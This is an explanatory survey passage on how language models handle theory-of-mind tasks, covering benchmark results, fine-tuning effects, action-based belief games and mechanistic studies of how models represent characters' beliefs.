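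If a test requires a general ability, training on one kind of belief story should help with other kinds too. Sclar and colleagues trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on about 80,000 ExploreToM questions. Its score rose from 68% to 95% on ToMi and from 30% to 59% on Hi-ToM, but only from 75% to 81% on BigToM. On FANToM, a set of long conversations, its score stayed below 1%, which Sclar and colleagues attribute to the length of the texts. The gains were largest on the two sets whose stories most resemble the training stories. But the ToMi score also depended on how many of the training stories contained differing beliefs, so the gains didn't come only from getting used to the format.

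*Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?* (2025) examined the effects of much smaller amounts of training. The researchers trained five Qwen models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on 3,200 questions, 2,000 in the style of Hi-ToM and 1,200 from ExploreToM. One method, reinforcement learning, had the model write out its reasoning and rewarded it for a correct final answer in the required format. The other, supervised fine-tuning, trained it to reproduce the correct answers.

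The table gives the scores for the smallest model and a 7-billion-parameter model. GPT-4o, without this training, scored 46% on the fourth-order questions and 62% on ToMi.

| Model and test | Before training | After reinforcement learning | After fine-tuning on answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion, fourth-order questions | 24% | 86% | 88% |
| 0.5 billion, ToMi | 29% | 54% | 78% |
| 7 billion, fourth-order questions | 18% | 95% | 94% |
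| 7 billion, ToMi | 55% | 81% | 81% |

Zhong and colleagues' rule works almost perfectly on both third- and fourth-order questions. The training questions went only up to the third order, but a model that had picked up the rule from third-order questions would do just as well on fourth-order ones. The study doesn't show that the models used this rule, but it could explain their apparent generalization to fourth-order questions.

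The ToMi scores are better evidence because ToMi was the only one of the five test sets that didn't come from a family used in training. Even so, ToMi and Hi-ToM share much of their wording, such as "entered", "exited" and "moved". A test on BigToM or ordinary prose would have shown more clearly how far the training carried over.

Reinforcement learning also changed the models' written reasoning. The 1.5-billion-parameter model wrote 88% less after training, while its Hi-ToM score rose from 41% to 79%. The smallest models often just repeated the answer. The 7-billion-parameter models kept reasoning at length, and their reasoning was useful. GPT-4o-mini's score on the fourth-order questions rose from 31% to 77% when the researchers gave it the reasoning from one of these models, with the conclusion removed.

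The study concludes that models may be able to solve current benchmarks without explicitly simulating anyone's mental states. That seems right about explicit simulation, but a model can track beliefs without writing anything down, just as people do, so short answers don't show that the small models had stopped tracking them. The stronger evidence against the benchmarks is that a tiny model overtook GPT-4o after training on a few thousand examples. Fine-tuning on answers also reduced the models' scores on school mathematics almost to zero, which suggests they had learned something quite narrow.

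The researchers also found that the correct answer is "yes" for 22% of all ExploreToM questions and "no" for only 4%, so a model that always says "yes" gets about 85% of the yes-or-no questions right. They left these questions out of the training data because the imbalance kept models from learning to reason correctly.

### From beliefs to behavior

By 2026, the older kinds of question no longer separated models well. *CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on 46 kinds of task, including plain stories about an object's location. On the kinds of task that earlier benchmarks had used, the models' average accuracy on most questions was between 90% and 100%. Second-order false beliefs were still about 15% harder than first-order ones. GPT-5.1 scored 96% on a task about hidden emotions but only 62% on one about whether seeing something leads to knowing it.

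A model that correctly answers questions about what people believe may still fail questions about what they will do. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tests this with 1,147 two-sentence stories. In one, a can of Pringles has moldy chips in it, and Mary picks up the can in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model has to answer whether Mary is aware of the mold, whether she will pay for the chips or report the mold, and, if she pays, whether that was reasonable. The stories avoid words like "sees" and "notices", so the model has to infer that Mary can't see into the can.

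| Model | Is she aware? | What will she do? | Was it reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |

(The GPT-5 results come from a later revision of the study.)

SimpleToM is a positive-only set, because the main character is unaware of the problem in every story. A model could get a perfect score by always answering that the character doesn't know, will carry on as normal and is acting reasonably, so the high scores in the first column are weak evidence of understanding. The low scores are more informative, since that rule can't produce them. GPT-4o's 15% on the last question is far below the 50% expected from guessing, which suggests that it usually judged Mary as if she knew about the mold.

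Reminding Claude 3.5 Sonnet of its own answer about Mary's awareness raised its score from 67% to 97% on what she will do and from 25% to 84% on whether her action was reasonable. GPT-4o, given the same kind of reminder, still reached only 42% on the question about reasonableness. A reminder also hints that awareness matters, so the improvement doesn't show that the models would have thought of it themselves. But it does suggest that Claude could use the belief and often hadn't considered it.

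### Acting on what others believe

A model that predicts what Mary will do is still answering a question about a story. In a 2025 position paper, Riemer and colleagues argued that theory-of-mind benchmarks are broken for language models. They found that models did much worse when they had to apply theory-of-mind reasoning in a repeated game.

*Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (Ackerman, 2026) uses a game in which the model is a character in the story. In one scenario, the model's teammate B puts an apple in a bag and leaves. An opponent then moves the apple to a box and puts a ball in the bag. The model is told that B will have to say what is in the bag. It can tell someone something, ask someone something, or pass. Telling or asking loses half a point, and a correct answer gains one point. The model should therefore tell B about the ball, for a net gain of half a point. If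 B already had a true belief, the model should pass to avoid losing the half point.

When Ackerman asked models directly what a mistaken teammate believed, they were right 99.7% of the time without any written reasoning. When the models had to decide whether to tell the teammate, they averaged 64.3%. Always telling or always passing would score 50%.

Part of this gap arises because the direct question covers only mistaken teammates, while the decision task also includes teammates who are right. Most of the models' unnecessary errors came from telling people things they already knew or shouldn't find out. A model that always tells its teammate the answer passes every false-belief scenario and fails every true-belief one, as the original-place rule does in a story. The gap was much smaller on a related task about whether the teammate knew of changes made in their absence, with scores of 95%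 in words and 89% in action.

Still, the models seem to have had real trouble using what they could report. When Ackerman replaced the story with a list of what each player knew, the score on the decision task rose to 97.4%, so the rules of the game didn't cause the trouble. Models that could reason in writing first also did much better, and the best were nearly perfect.

The game also provides some evidence that the more successful models were tracking beliefs. Adding irrelevant events had little consistent effect on them when they answered without reasoning, but adding more changes in what the characters knew lowered their scores. The networks from 2018, by contrast, had made errors when a single irrelevant sentence was added.

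*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) adapts ExploreToM so that a model gets a goal and has to create the beliefs it requires by moving people and objects. One goal from the practice round for human participants is for Olivia to be in the conference room, believing that a laptop is in the desk drawer when it is really in the filing cabinet. One solution is to put the laptop in the drawer while Olivia watches, send her to the conference room, and then move the laptop to the filing cabinet.

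Slater and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5's odds of success on false-belief goals were about a sixth of its odds on true-belief goals. That figure leaves out the part of their statistical model that accounts for the gap narrowing as a task combines more goals. Including it gives an odds ratio of about 0.21 for one goal, 0.27 for two and 0.35 for three. For a typical two-goal task, the statistical model predicts a success rate of about 75% for true beliefs and 45% for false ones.

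Slater and colleagues consider this reassuring because it suggests that models are better at informing people than at deceiving them. But the false-belief tasks also require more planning. Everyone starts in the same room, so a model can often create a true belief by making every change in front of everyone, without considering who knows what. To create a false belief, it has to control who sees which change. People, like the models, did worse on the false-belief tasks.

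The researchers also turned each task into a story with questions, which allows a direct comparison between answering and acting. These are the results for the 440 false-belief tasks:

| | Passed as questions | Passed by acting |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 48% |
| GPT-5 | 77% | 80% |
| People | not tested | 55% |

Claude clearly found acting harder than answering questions. GPT-5 did about equally well at both, but often on different tasks. It passed 74 tasks only by acting and 62 only by answering questions, so its answers about a situation did not reliably predict whether it could bring that situation about.

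## Does the inside of a model show whether it tracks beliefs?

A model's internals show to some extent whether it tracks beliefs. When models read short, simple stories, researchers have found internal signals for who did what and who saw it, and altering those signals changes the models' answers. A model that always named the original place could do so without these signals. But most of this work is on small open models, and it doesn't show that they have any part used only for reasoning about minds.

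A language model turns each word of a text into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer updates a word's numbers using those of earlier words, and the answer comes out of the last layer. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can record or change these numbers at any layer.

### Probes and interventions

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a fact from a model's internal numbers. A researcher runs the model on many stories, records its numbers at the end of each, and trains the probe to predict where Sally thinks the marble is. If the probe is also right about new stories, the numbers contain that information.

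In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) probed two small models, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the probes could read the main character's belief and the real state of the world separately.

A working probe doesn't show that the model uses what the probe reads, because the model's internal numbers may contain information that never affects the answer. An intervention tests this by changing some of the numbers and checking whether the answer changes. Zhu and colleagues shifted the numbers in the directions their probes had found, and the models' performance on theory-of-mind tasks changed. Later studies mostly copy numbers from one story into another. If copying a few numbers from a story whose answer is "box" makes the model answer "box" in a story whose answer is "basket", those numbers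 affect the answer.

Neither probing nor copying activations between stories can show that a model tracks beliefs if every test story involves a false belief. In those stories, Sally always believes the object is in its original place, so a probe trained to detect her belief could be detecting the original place instead. Copying the activations for her belief into another story would also copy the original place. Stories in which Sally watches the move separate the two, because she then believes the object is in its new place.

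### Blue cups and red cups

In July 2026, Steele and colleagues published a study of how models distinguish a character's belief from reality. In one of their texts, Anna paints a cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees Anna but not Ben, so Carol should think the cup is blue. The researchers varied who paints first and whom Carol sees. She is wrong about the color if she sees only the first painter and right if she sees only the last. In this mixed set, a model that always names the first color or always names the last gets half the answers right.

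Qwen2.5-3B, with 3 billion parameters, got 87% right, but it did 28 points better when Carol had seen the last painter, so it favored the most recent color. Three models with about 7 billion parameters did well in either order. When the researchers edited the text so that Carol saw the other painter, Qwen2.5-7B changed its answer in 99% of cases, while the answer under either fixed rule would have stayed the same. As with BigToM, though, a model could also do this by matching a phrase, here the name after "sees".

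For the internal experiments, the researchers also used texts that state the belief outright, such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." The order of the two sentences varies, and the text ends with either "Anna thinks the cup is" or "In fact the cup is". An automated search then looks for a small part of the numbers the model computes that controls the color in the answer. If the researchers copy this part from the model's run on a text about a red cup into its run on a text about a blue cup, the model answers "red".

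They call this slice the value slot. A slot they had found using stated beliefs also worked on beliefs like Carol's, which the model has to infer. In models without instruction training, a slot found using either kind of belief had 74% to 97% as much control over the other kind as over its own. Both kinds therefore seem to reach the same slot, but a stated belief goes in directly, while an inferred one depends on what the character saw. Adding a sentence about what Anna saw left her stated belief unchanged in 95% to 100% of cases.

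The slot also controlled answers about reality nearly as strongly as it controlled answers about belief. It holds a color but doesn't determine whether the model reports that color as Anna's belief or as the truth.

That choice happens at the question. Steele and colleagues took a second slice from the end of a text about someone's belief about a different object in a different color, such as a green hat, and copied it into a question about the cup. In every case, the model's answer switched from the cup's real color to the color Anna believed it was. If the slice had carried a color, the answer would have been "green". A matching slice switched answers from belief to reality. The researchers call these slices routers. When they deleted the belief router from OLMo-2-7B, accuracy on belief questions fell from 96% to zero, while deleting a random slice of the same size made almost no difference.

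The study also shows how a probe can mislead. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a probe at the color word identified with perfect accuracy whether the color came from the sentence about belief or the one about reality. But changing the value slot at that word moved both kinds of answer alike. Someone who saw only the probe result would probably conclude that the model separates the two there.

However, Anna is always wrong in the router experiments' texts that state both a belief and a reality, so this part of the study is a positive-only set. The belief router might select what Anna thinks or just the color that isn't real. In one relevant check, Steele and colleagues copied in the belief router when the question was already about belief. This should have changed nothing, but it sometimes disrupted the answer in the Qwen models, and the result for Mistral was inconclusive. They attribute this to the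 unusual numbers that such copying creates. A more direct test would add a second character who is right about the cup, because the correct answer about that character is the real color.

### Looking back through the story

The account of how a model infers Carol's belief comes from an earlier study, *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025). In its stories, Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla fills a cup with coffee. The model is asked what one of them believes a container holds, and the correct answer is "unknown" if that person couldn't have seen it filled. Llama-3-70B-Instruct was right 95% of the time when the story didn't mention who could see whom and 92% when it did.

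As the model reads, it labels Bob as the first character and the bottle as the first object, and stores copies of both labels with the word "beer". When the question mentions Bob and the bottle, the same labels appear at the end of the text, and the model uses them to find the answer in two steps. It first finds that the answer is "the first drink", then retrieves the word "beer".

An intervention separated these two steps. The answer to one story was "coffee", the second drink mentioned. The researchers replaced some of the model's internal numbers for that story with numbers from another story, where the answer was "tea", the first drink mentioned. When they copied from a late layer, the model answered "tea", so those numbers encoded the word itself. When they copied from a middle layer, it answered "beer", which was wrong for both stories but was the first drink in the original one. The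 middle-layer numbers therefore encoded a position in the story rather than a word, which would be hard to show as clearly with a probe.

The model gives a sentence such as "Bob can observe Carla's actions" its own label, which lets it use what Carla did to answer a question about Bob. The researchers copied the model's internal numbers for such a sentence and for the question into a story where the character couldn't see, and the model's answer changed from "unknown" to the drink.

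The model stores who did what and infers who knew about it when the question is asked. It doesn't seem to keep a separate, updated record for each character, so this isn't quite belief tracking as I defined it earlier. But the answer does depend on what the character saw, which matters most for distinguishing tracking from the original-place rule.

Nobody in the Bob and Carla stories is mistaken, since each container is filled only once. To study mistaken beliefs, Prakash and colleagues used BigToM, whose stories come in true-belief and false-belief versions. They copied Llama-3-70B-Instruct's activations for the sentence about what the character noticed from one version to the other, and the model switched to the other answer. They could not have done this with false-belief stories alone. They call these results preliminary, and the slices of activations they found differed from those in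 their own stories, though both seemed to serve the same function.

The prompt also helped the models considerably by telling them to track each character's belief and explaining that a belief forms only when a character acts or observes an action. The interventions covered only stories that the model had answered correctly, so they explain only its successes. When the researchers added a third character, none of the three models they studied could reliably handle the stories that specified who could see whom.

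### Beliefs and photographs

Children's failures on the false-photograph task raised the question of whether the Sally-Anne test measures anything specific to beliefs. Sahin (2026) examined the same question in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct in an undergraduate thesis, *A Mechanistic Investigation of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*. Sahin varied the character's belief, the state of the world and the correct answer across matched prompts, and found a group of attention heads (components that move information between words) that respond when an earlier representation of the world no longer matches the current one. These heads affected the answer whether the outdated representation was someone's belief or a photograph.

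Sahin concludes that the model neither memorized false-belief stories nor has machinery specifically for minds. *On Emergent Social World Models* instead looks for units that respond more strongly to stories about mental states than to controls such as stories about outdated pictures. It finds suggestive evidence that models use some of the same machinery for theory of mind and for understanding what speakers mean. Both results can be true, since a search for what distinguishes beliefs from pictures will miss any machinery used for both.

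A mechanism that also handles outdated photographs could still track beliefs. But to do so, it would have to respond differently when Sally saw the move, and comparing false beliefs with outdated photographs doesn't test that.

### Damaging a model on purpose

Another kind of intervention switches off part of a model to see what it can no longer do. *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that runs such experiments itself. In one, a model is told about someone's false belief, for instance that James thinks the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles when it is in New Jersey. It is then asked either what the person believes or what is true.

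Switching off one attention head in Pythia-1B, a model with a billion parameters, cut its accuracy on belief questions from 86% to 34%, while its accuracy on questions about the facts stayed at 71%. Switching off three other heads cut accuracy on the facts from 78% to 21% and raised accuracy on beliefs to 100%. A test with only belief questions would have shown this second change as an improvement, but the model was probably repeating the person's belief whatever the question was.

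Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, found the same problem on a larger scale. They looked for parameters that matter for theory-of-mind tasks but not for ordinary text, and replaced them with an average value. This changed at most five in every 100,000 parameters in the parts they altered. They then tested the models on Kosinski's stories, including the true-belief controls. Scores usually fell on both kinds of story, but in four of the 14 models that use a method called rotary position encoding, the score on false-belief contents stories went up. These are the contents scores for two of them, before and after the damage:

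| Kind of story | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| False belief | 87.5% → 96% | 18.5% → 54.5% |
| Correct label | 74% → 63.5% | 47% → 56% |
| Someone tells the character | 89.5% → 66.5% | 77% → 40% |
| Open container | 41% → 17% | 58% → 45.5% |

The damage hardly changed Qwen's average over all eight kinds of task, including the transfer stories (38.3% before and 38.1% after). A reader who saw only the first row would conclude that it had nearly tripled Qwen's ability to reason about beliefs.

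Wu and colleagues tried about 25 levels of damage on each model and reported the level that lowered its theory-of-mind performance most, which makes the parameters look somewhat more important than they are. The damage also made models worse at repeating a passage word for word, and most did worse on a general knowledge exam. The parameters seem to affect how a model uses word positions, and Jamba, which doesn't use rotary encoding to represent those positions, didn't get worse.

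In a press release from Stevens Institute of Technology, one of the researchers says that models use such patterns to form internal "beliefs". The experiment supports the weaker claim that answering questions about beliefs depends on tracking word positions. That is unsurprising if models label characters and objects by their order, as in the lookback study, but many tasks unrelated to beliefs also depend on word positions.

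### When sensitivity to belief appears

*Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (June 2026) measures models' answers at many points during training, rather than their internal numbers. It uses Trott and colleagues' 192 passages and adds questions about plain facts, such as where the object was at the start and who moved it.

OLMo 2 13B learned to say where the object was before it did well on belief questions, and it usually stayed better at questions about the object's location. This could be because belief tracking builds on object tracking, or just because location questions are easier.

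Only the 7- and 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 models rose above chance on the belief task, and only late in their main phase of training. Pythia models of similar sizes, trained on roughly a tenth as much text, stayed at chance. So did the smallest OLMo 2 model, despite being trained on a large amount of text. Large size and extensive training both seem necessary.

Towards the end of that phase, OLMo 2 13B suddenly improved on false-belief passages that end with an action, such as going to get the wine. At the same time, it got worse on true-belief passages that end with "thinks", so at least part of the gain came from a shift towards naming the original place. With false-belief scores alone, the improvement would have looked as if the model had just acquired theory of mind.

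The researchers also asked about the character who moved the object, who always knows where it is. After the word "thinks", the 13B model favored the original place for this character too. It was more likely to name the original place for the mover when the other character had missed the move. The model may detect that someone in the story has an outdated belief without reliably connecting that belief to the right person. The heads Sahin described could produce this error, but that study used a different model, and nobody has looked for them in OLMo 2.

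### Do the findings carry over to larger models?

The best evidence that models of different sizes use the same mechanism comes from the lookback study, which found it in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and in Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, a model nearly 30 times as large. There is less evidence for the shared value slot and the routers, which Steele and colleagues found in three model families, but only in models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 made no errors on the painting stories, but that doesn't show whether they use the same mechanism.

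The model size at which an ability appears also depends on how researchers prompt the model. Given four solved examples, Qwen2.5-3B handled the painting stories in either order but still didn't keep a stated belief apart from reality. On second-order beliefs, the base version of Qwen2.5-7B scored 9% and the instruction-trained version 94%, yet the base version was almost always right when the prompt walked it through the two steps. A small model's low score may therefore reflect the prompt rather than a lack of ability.

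Oliver Steele, the shared-slot study's first author, warns in his notes, *The Lookback Mechanism*, that the mechanism varies by model and task, so researchers have to test each stage again in a new model. Outsiders can't do this for the leading commercial models because the companies don't release the parameters. Many newer models also reason in writing before they answer, whereas these experiments looked at answers of a word or two. A model that writes "Sally didn't see the move" can read that sentence back later, so part of its record of her belief may be in the text it has written.
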